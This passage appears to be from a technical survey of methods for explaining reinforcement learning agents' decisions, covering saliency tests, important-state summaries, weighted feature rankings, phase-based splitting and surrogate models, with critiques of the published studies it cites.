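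Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. They trained a network, VisionMask, to produce a saliency map for each of an agent's actions, and compared it with five other methods in four video games, a 3D shooting game and a driving simulation. Their *deletion* test removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the probability of the chosen action, which should fall quickly if the ranking is right. Their *insertion* test adds pixels in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. They also measured how often the agent still chose the same action when it saw only what the map highlighted.

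VisionMask did best on nearly all of these measures, but the results also show how much depends on the choice of test:

- In Super Mario Bros., the older method RISE had a slightly better deletion score than VisionMask (18.9 against 20.4, where lower is better) and a much worse insertion score (38.0 against 67.6, where higher is better).
- The perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues preserved the agent's action in 17% of Super Mario Bros. states and in 93% of states in the driving simulation.
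- In the driving simulation, the deletion scores of all six methods lay between 19.8 and 20.9, so the test could hardly tell them apart.
- Filling removed areas with black instead of the game's background improved VisionMask's deletion score in Super Mario Bros. from 20.4 to 16.8 and worsened its insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7.

VisionMask also has an advantage because its training rewards maps that preserve the agent's action, which is close to what the tests measure. More importantly for a global ranking, the tests evaluate one frame at a time and don't measure the return, so a method can score well by finding the pixels behind thousands of decisions that make no difference to the game.

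Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tested a robot-control model that receives two camera views, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and a written instruction. For each of 30 simulated tasks, they divided one successful run into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movements changed, and ranked each input in each phase as a separate unit. They then replaced the top one to five units, ran the agent again, and recorded how often it still succeeded. A second test kept only the top units and replaced everything else.

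| How the units were ranked | Success lost by removing top units | Success regained by keeping only top units |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one unit is removed | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Each score is the area under a curve plotted against the number of units, and higher is better in both columns. The Shapley ranking unsurprisingly came first, since Kim and Park computed their Shapley values by replacing inputs and rerunning the robot, just as the test does. Its lead over the ranking from removing one unit at a time was not statistically clear in the removal test.

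The third row is the most relevant to weighted rankings, because the immediate change in the action is close to what an unweighted behaviour score measures. Ranking by this change achieved about three quarters of the best ranking's improvement over random order. If this carries over to other agents, effects on actions already contain most of the information about outcomes, and state weights can add only a limited improvement. But these units already separate one phase of the task from another, so an average over the whole run could do worse.

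The experiment also supports the explanation of why individually harmless features can matter together. Kim and Park selected 38 pairs of inputs from different phases that seemed to overlap, and tested them again in new runs. On average, a pair's joint effect on success was 0.066 lower than the sum of its separate effects, as expected if each input partly replaced the other.

One study repeated the ranking with four kinds of replacement: average values, grey images, blurring and random noise. The rank correlations between the four rankings were 0.73 to 0.82. The order in a blinding test probably also depends somewhat on whether the analyst fixes a feature at its mean or replaces it another way.

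### What people learned from important states

Another way to test an explanation is to measure whether it helps people. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined important states and local scores, the two components of a weighted ranking, but showed them as videos. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched clips of three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had trained on the normal game score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

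Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Two groups saw five random clips per agent, and two saw five clips that a variant of HIGHLIGHTS had chosen for their importance and variety. One group of each kind also saw green highlighting on the parts of the screen that had contributed to the agent's decisions.

Huber and colleagues measured a state's importance by the difference between its best and second-best Q-values, instead of the Q-gap. They concluded that the lowest Q-value, which the Q-gap uses, could be arbitrary because two of the agents rarely chose some of the nine joystick actions. Some of the nine have the same effect in many situations. The measure avoids relying on badly estimated Q-values, but it misses important states where several actions are equally good. For example, it is zero at the top of the vacuum cleaner's staircase, where three actions are safe and one is disastrous.

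Participants picked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. In a separate task they chose the better player from each pair of agents:

| Clips | Average object score | Correct choices of the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with highlighting | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | 2.50 | 70% |
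| Important, with highlighting | 2.55 | 71% |

Important clips raised the object score significantly, both without highlighting (p = 0.008) and with it (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose the better agent, but the difference was significant only between the groups without highlighting (p = 0.014).

Highlighting had no significant benefit in either task. With random clips, the object score fell by half. The published p-value of 0.965 comes from a test of whether highlighting helps, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. That is weak evidence after so many comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless. When people described the agents' strategies in their own words, those who saw important clips with highlighting scored somewhat better than those who saw the same clips without it (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088). They more often noticed that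 the agents mainly responded to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings.

Most participants did not mention the highlighting when they explained their answers, and some said it was hard to follow in a moving picture. Measuring what people learn seems much more informative than asking them whether an explanation helped. Zuo and colleagues asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped, and over 89% answered positively.

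The study tested displays rather than numerical rankings. Its results suggest that the choice of states strongly affects what people understand, which is encouraging for weighting, but they can't show that weighted scores are more accurate. Two of the researchers decided in advance which objects counted as correct, based on how they had trained the agents. The agents may have relied on other things, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way yet to know.

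### A test of the weights

No published study seems to have compared weighted and unweighted feature rankings of the same agent against any outside measure. Such a comparison would need only small additions to the blinding study.

The test should use ten agents for each of the six tasks, each trained with a different random seed. With only 8 to 27 features, the correlation from a single agent is too uncertain, and that agent may not be typical for the task.

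The test averages the same local scores for each agent in three ways: with equal weights, with weights based on how much is at stake in each state, and with random weights. The random weights come from shifting each episode's sequence of stakes-based weights by a random number of steps, repeated 1,000 times. The shifted weights are just as uneven as the originals and their high values still come in runs, but those high values no longer fall on the states where most is at stake. If the shifted weights do as well as the stakes-based ones, any advantage over equal weights does not come from tracking the stakes.

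One way to test the rankings is to hide each feature in every state for 100 episodes, as Engelhardt and colleagues did, and record the loss of return. The next step is to hide the top two to five features of each ranking together. Robots that fall as soon as features are hidden also need a version of the test that hides them only for short periods.

One test is to hide each feature from the agent only in states whose weight is in the top tenth of the logged weights. The control is to hide that feature for the same number of steps in other states.

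The weightings can be compared by computing, for each agent, the rank correlation between importance and loss under each weighting, then averaging the differences in correlation over agents. The error bars should come from resampling whole tasks and agents, because features of the same agent are not independent. The weight and the cut-off for high-weight states need to be chosen before anyone looks at the results.

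The six tasks have 88 features in total, so each form of single-feature blinding takes 88,000 episodes. Running all three forms (blinding everywhere, only in high-weight states, and only in the control states) would take 264,000.

It would help to include a task with a known answer. Wang and colleagues describe one with a single step, two features s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1, and the reward 100s₂ + a·s₁ for an action *a* between −1 and 1. The best policy chooses −1 if s₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, and ignores s₂. If both features are independent and evenly distributed, the methods give these results:

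| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution of the action | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution of the Q-value | 0.25 | 50 |
| The same, weighted by the Q-gap | 0.25 | 50 |
| Return lost when the feature is fixed at its mean | 0.5 | 0 |

The blinding results agree with the attribution of the action. The Q-value scores rank the wrong feature first by a factor of 200, and the weights don't change this, because the Q-gap depends only on s₁ while the large scores come from s₂. A test should be able to detect this error before it is used on a robot.

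Hiding features in every state and hiding them only in high-weight states test different claims. If stakes-based weights outperform both equal and random weights when features are hidden in every state, they make the ranking a better guide to what the agent needs. If they outperform them only when features are hidden in high-weight states, the ranking describes those states and should be labeled that way. That second result is also partly expected, because the same Q-values determine both the weights and the states where features are hidden. It would be more convincing if the stakes were measured independently, for example by forcing different actions in a simulator and comparing the returns.

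In the results so far, the correlation in Swimmer is already −0.91, which leaves little room for weights to improve it. Weights also seem unlikely to help in Hopper. Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah look like the most informative tasks for testing them.

An analyst with a simulator can run a small version of this test on a single agent. Only features whose order differs between the two rankings can show which ranking is better. For the driving agent, equal weights put lane offset first and the Q-gap puts pedestrian distance first, so the analyst hides each of these features in turn and compares the returns. The drives have to include enough pedestrians for the difference to show.

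## When one ranking hides different situations

A ranking can pass a blinding test and still describe no state that the agent is ever in. Suppose that cleaning and returning to the dock each make up half of the total weight in the vacuum cleaner's log, with these absolute scores:

| | Cleaning | Returning to dock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt sensor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Distance to wall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
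| Battery charge | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The distance to the wall ranks first overall, although it ranks second in every state. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. If cleaning gets more than two thirds of the weight, the dirt sensor ranks first, but the ranking is then wrong for the trip home.

### Before and after the pick-up

The Taxi game has this structure. The features are the taxi's x- and y-coordinates, the passenger's location (one of four places, or inside the taxi) and the destination. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for a delivery. Beechey and colleagues explain an optimal agent's choice of action in two states.

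In one state the passenger is still waiting, and the taxi drives south to reach them. The passenger's location contributes by far the most to this action, and the two coordinates contribute less. The destination has a slightly negative score, probably for the same reason that knowing it can lower the expected return. In the other state the passenger is on board. The passenger's location and the destination now contribute most, in similar amounts. (These results come from the 2025 paper. The 2023 version accidentally swapped the contributions of x and y.)

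Two states are a small sample, but the pattern is probably general, because in this game the best route to a waiting passenger doesn't depend on their destination. Suppose the passenger's location scores 0.50 before the pick-up and 0.35 afterwards, and the destination scores 0.05 and then 0.35. If both phases have equal weight, the averages are 0.425 and 0.20, so the passenger's location looks about twice as important as the destination. But it is ten times as important before the pick-up and equally important afterwards.

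Beechey and colleagues' version of Mastermind is a more extreme case, because its features are the squares of the game board. The empty bottom row explains the agent's first guess, while the clue about correctly placed letters contributes most to its second. The squares in a row hold no clues until the agent has made its guess for that row, so a global ranking of squares partly reflects how long games last.

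### Three phases of a flight

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer an aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading. The agent's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

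Saliency was measured as the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input throughout one flight of about 315 steps. In the first 140 steps, the coordinates of the zone the aircraft had to avoid had high saliency, and the target gradually gained importance. The saliency of the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. After step 200, the target dominated, and the aircraft's x-coordinate became more prominent as the aircraft lined up for the exit. An unweighted average over the flight would give the avoidance phase, steps 150 to 200, only 16% of the total weight, although the main danger lies there.

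The evidence is weaker than this account suggests, because it comes from a single flight and the gradients explain the agent's estimated return, not its turns. The zone's centre is also fixed at (20, 20) in the set-up that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, so its two coordinates never change and give the agent no new information. The gradients for these inputs show how the estimate would change if the zone moved, which never happened in training. SHAP with a baseline of visited states would give both coordinates a score of exactly zero at every step.

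Splitting a summary into phases therefore doesn't correct scores that were already misleading. It makes sense to remove constant inputs before looking for phases.

### Splitting states by their features

The phases of a flight are easy to name, but an analyst often doesn't know in advance which situations to separate. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, find them automatically and draw the result as an *Abstract Policy Graph*:

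1. Collect logged states in which the trained agent would still take the recorded action, and group them by that action.
2. In each group, compute the importance of every yes-or-no feature *f*:
$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$
where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in which the feature is absent and present, and q₀ and q₁ are the average expected returns in those states.
3. Find the group and feature with the largest importance, ignoring its sign, and split that group by the feature's value.
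4. Repeat until no feature in any group has an importance above a chosen threshold.
5. Count how often the agent moves from each group to each other group, and draw these transitions as arrows.

Each final group has a short description because it is defined only by the features that matter there. Topin and Veloso tested the method on simulated production tasks in which making one item can use up others. One group in their example contains every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3. In these states, the agent always makes item 1, whatever other items it has.

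With 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. The method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time when given a tenth of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when given 80% of them. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many features matter in a typical state. If most don't, labeling every feature unimportant would also score well.

The importance formula can miss rare situations. Suppose half of the states where the vacuum cleaner goes forward have dirt ahead, and the expected return is 6 points higher in those states. The battery is low in 5% of the forward states, and the expected return is 7 points lower there. Dirt has an importance of 6 × 0.5 = 3, while low battery has only 7 × 0.22 ≈ 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the method never separates the low-battery states. Computing the shares and averages with state weights would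 help. If each low-battery state counts 20 times, low battery makes up about half of the weight and its importance rises to about 3.5.

The formula uses expected returns, so it can also merge states where the agent takes the same action for different reasons. Topin and Veloso note that their method works with other measures, so an analyst could split on the local attributions instead. Continuous features need cut-offs, such as "charge below 10%", before the split.

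### Grouping states by attention

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, group states by the features that the agent needs in them. Their method learns the groups and an *attention map* for each group, which gives every feature a number between 0 and 1:

1. A neural network takes a state and outputs the probability that it belongs to each group.
2. A second function turns these probabilities into an attention map *g*.
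3. The map blends the state *s* with a baseline state s₀, usually the start of an episode: ŝ = g·s + (1 − g)·s₀, feature by feature. A feature with attention 0 takes its baseline value, and a feature with attention 1 keeps its own.
4. Training adjusts both parts so that the agent's action probabilities for ŝ stay close to those for *s*. It also favours small attention values and a clear assignment of each state to one group. The agent itself doesn't change.

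In Flappy Bird, the agent chooses when a bird flaps its wings to fly through gaps between pipes. Before the first pipe appears, the agent relies on the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation. Once pipes are in view, the height hardly matters, probably because the pipes' positions provide the same information. In a group of states where the bird flaps to pass the nearest pipe, the agent relies most on the lower edge of the gap. A global ranking would combine all of these situations.

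To test the groups, Bekkemoen and Langseth replaced the agent with a rule that always takes the same action within a group. In Flappy Bird, the rule averaged 458 points with 11 attention groups, compared with the agent's 480, and about 2 points with groups made by clustering Shapley values. In CartPole, it earned the maximum of 500 with the attention groups and 50 with the Shapley groups. The comparison gives attention an advantage because its training explicitly preserves the agent's action probabilities, while the Shapley groups came from ordinary clustering. In Acrobot and Mountain Car, clustering the agent's internal activations worked somewhat better than attention.

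A feature can have zero attention even if the agent uses it. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, one group of states has almost no attention on either position or speed. The agent acts in those states as it would at the start of an episode, so replacing both features with their starting values doesn't change its action. A baseline other than the starting state could give a different map.

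Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by hand after inspecting several runs. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen a different number, so anyone who uses the method should check whether the groups reappear in new data.

### Replacing the agent with a simpler rule

Another remedy is to train a *surrogate*, a simple, human-readable model that imitates the agent. A decision tree, for example, can use different features in different situations, which a single ranking can't show.

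Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed SILVER, a method that builds surrogates from Shapley values. It computes the Shapley values of all features in each visited state and clusters the states by these values, with one cluster per action. It then finds borderline states, whose Shapley values are about equally far from the centres of two clusters, and fits a line through them. This line separates the states where the agent takes one action from those where it takes another.

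In CartPole, SILVER produced this rule for one agent:

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018 > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{push left}$$

Here x and θ are the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the dotted symbols are their speeds. If the sum is not positive, the rule pushes right. The rules for all three agents that Li and colleagues tested reached the maximum of 500 points in ten episodes.

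A short rule is easy to check by hand. In the standard version of Mountain Car, the speed never exceeds 0.07, so two of the three rules that Li and colleagues print would always push right. A car that only pushes right can't leave the valley, yet Li and colleagues report that these two rules outperformed the original agents. Perhaps those agents used rescaled inputs, which would also change the meaning of the coefficients.

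A linear rule has the same limitation as a global ranking, because it gives each feature one coefficient for all states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) also fits decision trees. To get training data, Qian and Zhao find one borderline state for each pair of actions and record the action the agent would choose there. This yields only 36 training states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18.

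*Fidelity* is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly, while a decision tree for RoadRunner had a fidelity of only 54.7% but scored higher than the agent it imitated. Fidelity is an unweighted average over states, so every disagreement counts equally, however much it matters. Many of RoadRunner's 18 joystick actions are also probably interchangeable in most situations.

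ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, drops the borderline states and trains its surrogates on every state that the agent visited. It still computes Shapley values, but only to explain the agent's decisions, so the surrogates would be exactly the same without them. Qian and colleagues tested three kinds of surrogate on LunarLander agents trained with three standard algorithms. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's:

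| Agent's training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

For the DQN agent, the decision tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression (78.0% versus 73.0%), but logistic regression scored more than four times as many points. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That is sensible for choosing a controller, but a surrogate that scores twice as many points as the agent does not describe the agent faithfully.

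A better measure for explanation would be the Q-value lost by taking the surrogate's action instead of the agent's, averaged over the states that the surrogate visits. By the performance difference lemma, this average determines the difference in return. Reporting it alongside plain fidelity would show both how often the surrogate differs from the agent and how much the differences matter.

Qian and colleagues print only three levels of questions in their trees so that people can read them, but they measured return and fidelity with the full trees. The reported scores therefore don't show how well the printed trees describe the agents. Publishing the printed trees' fidelity as well would be more informative, even if it is lower.

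The trees are also only as readable as their features. In LunarLander, one path tests the lander's vertical speed, then its turning speed, then its vertical speed again, and ends with firing the main engine. In Ms. Pac-Man, though, the 16 features are unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a reader can learn from a tree that feature 13 matters but not what it represents in the game.

### Rankings that change during training

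An agent's reliance on features can also change as it learns. *Attention Trajectories*, published in November 2025, tracks aggregated saliency during training. Comparing rankings from different stages needs care because training changes both the agent's responses and the states it visits.

For example, a robot vacuum cleaner early in training might have a low battery in 20% of the states it visits, with a score of 0.3 for battery charge in those states and zero elsewhere. After more training, it has a low battery in only 5% of states, but the score in those states has risen to 0.6. The average importance of battery charge has fallen from 0.06 to 0.03, although the agent now responds to a low battery twice as strongly.

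To separate changes in the agent's responses from changes in the states it visits, the analyst can save copies of the agent during training and score the features for each copy on one fixed set of states with the same baseline data. Any difference in scores then comes from the agent's responses. Scoring each copy on the states it visits shows the combined effect. The fixed set should include states from several stages of training, because a well-trained agent may no longer visit the situations that caused early failures.

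### When to split the ranking

The best groups to try are usually those that follow from the task, such as whether a passenger is on board. If there are no obvious candidates, an Abstract Policy Graph or a clustering method can suggest some. The next step is to compare how much the scores vary between and within groups. For feature *i*, the total weighted variance of the absolute scores is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k W_k\,(I_{i,k}-I_i)^2}_{\text{between groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k W_k\,V_{i,k}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

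where W_k is group *k*'s share of the total weight, I_{i,k} is the feature's importance within the group, and V_{i,k} is the weighted variance of its scores there. In the Taxi example with made-up scores, suppose that the scores within each phase have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the phases then accounts for 69% of the variance for the destination and 36% for the passenger's location.

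A reasonable rule is to split the ranking when the order or rough proportions of the leading features differ between groups by more than the error bars. A high percentage alone doesn't justify a split, because if every score is twice as large in one group as in the other, the groups differ greatly but have the same ranking.

Each group should have its own ranking, along with its share of the states and of the total weight. In the driving example, hazards would appear with 5% of the states and 72% of the weight. Readers can recover the overall ranking by multiplying each group's scores by its share of the weight, then adding the results for each feature across groups.

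As with state weights, the baseline should come from all visited states. Otherwise the passenger's location, which is always "in the taxi" after the pick-up, would score zero in that phase.

Clustering states by their scores can create differences that aren't real. If a feature's scores are pure noise with a normal distribution, dividing the states at the median score gives two groups that appear to explain 64% of the variance. To check for this, the analyst can describe each group by a rule about the features, such as "battery below 10%", and apply the rule to new episodes. If the groups reflect only noise in the scores, the difference should disappear in the new episodes.

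Another useful check is to resample whole episodes, regroup the states and count how often the same pairs end up together. The result should be compared with chance, since two random divisions into equal halves agree on about half of all pairs. A group that occurs in only one or two episodes can't support its own ranking, however many states it contains. If the groups change from sample to sample, a single ranking is safer, with the spread of each feature's scores shown next to its average.
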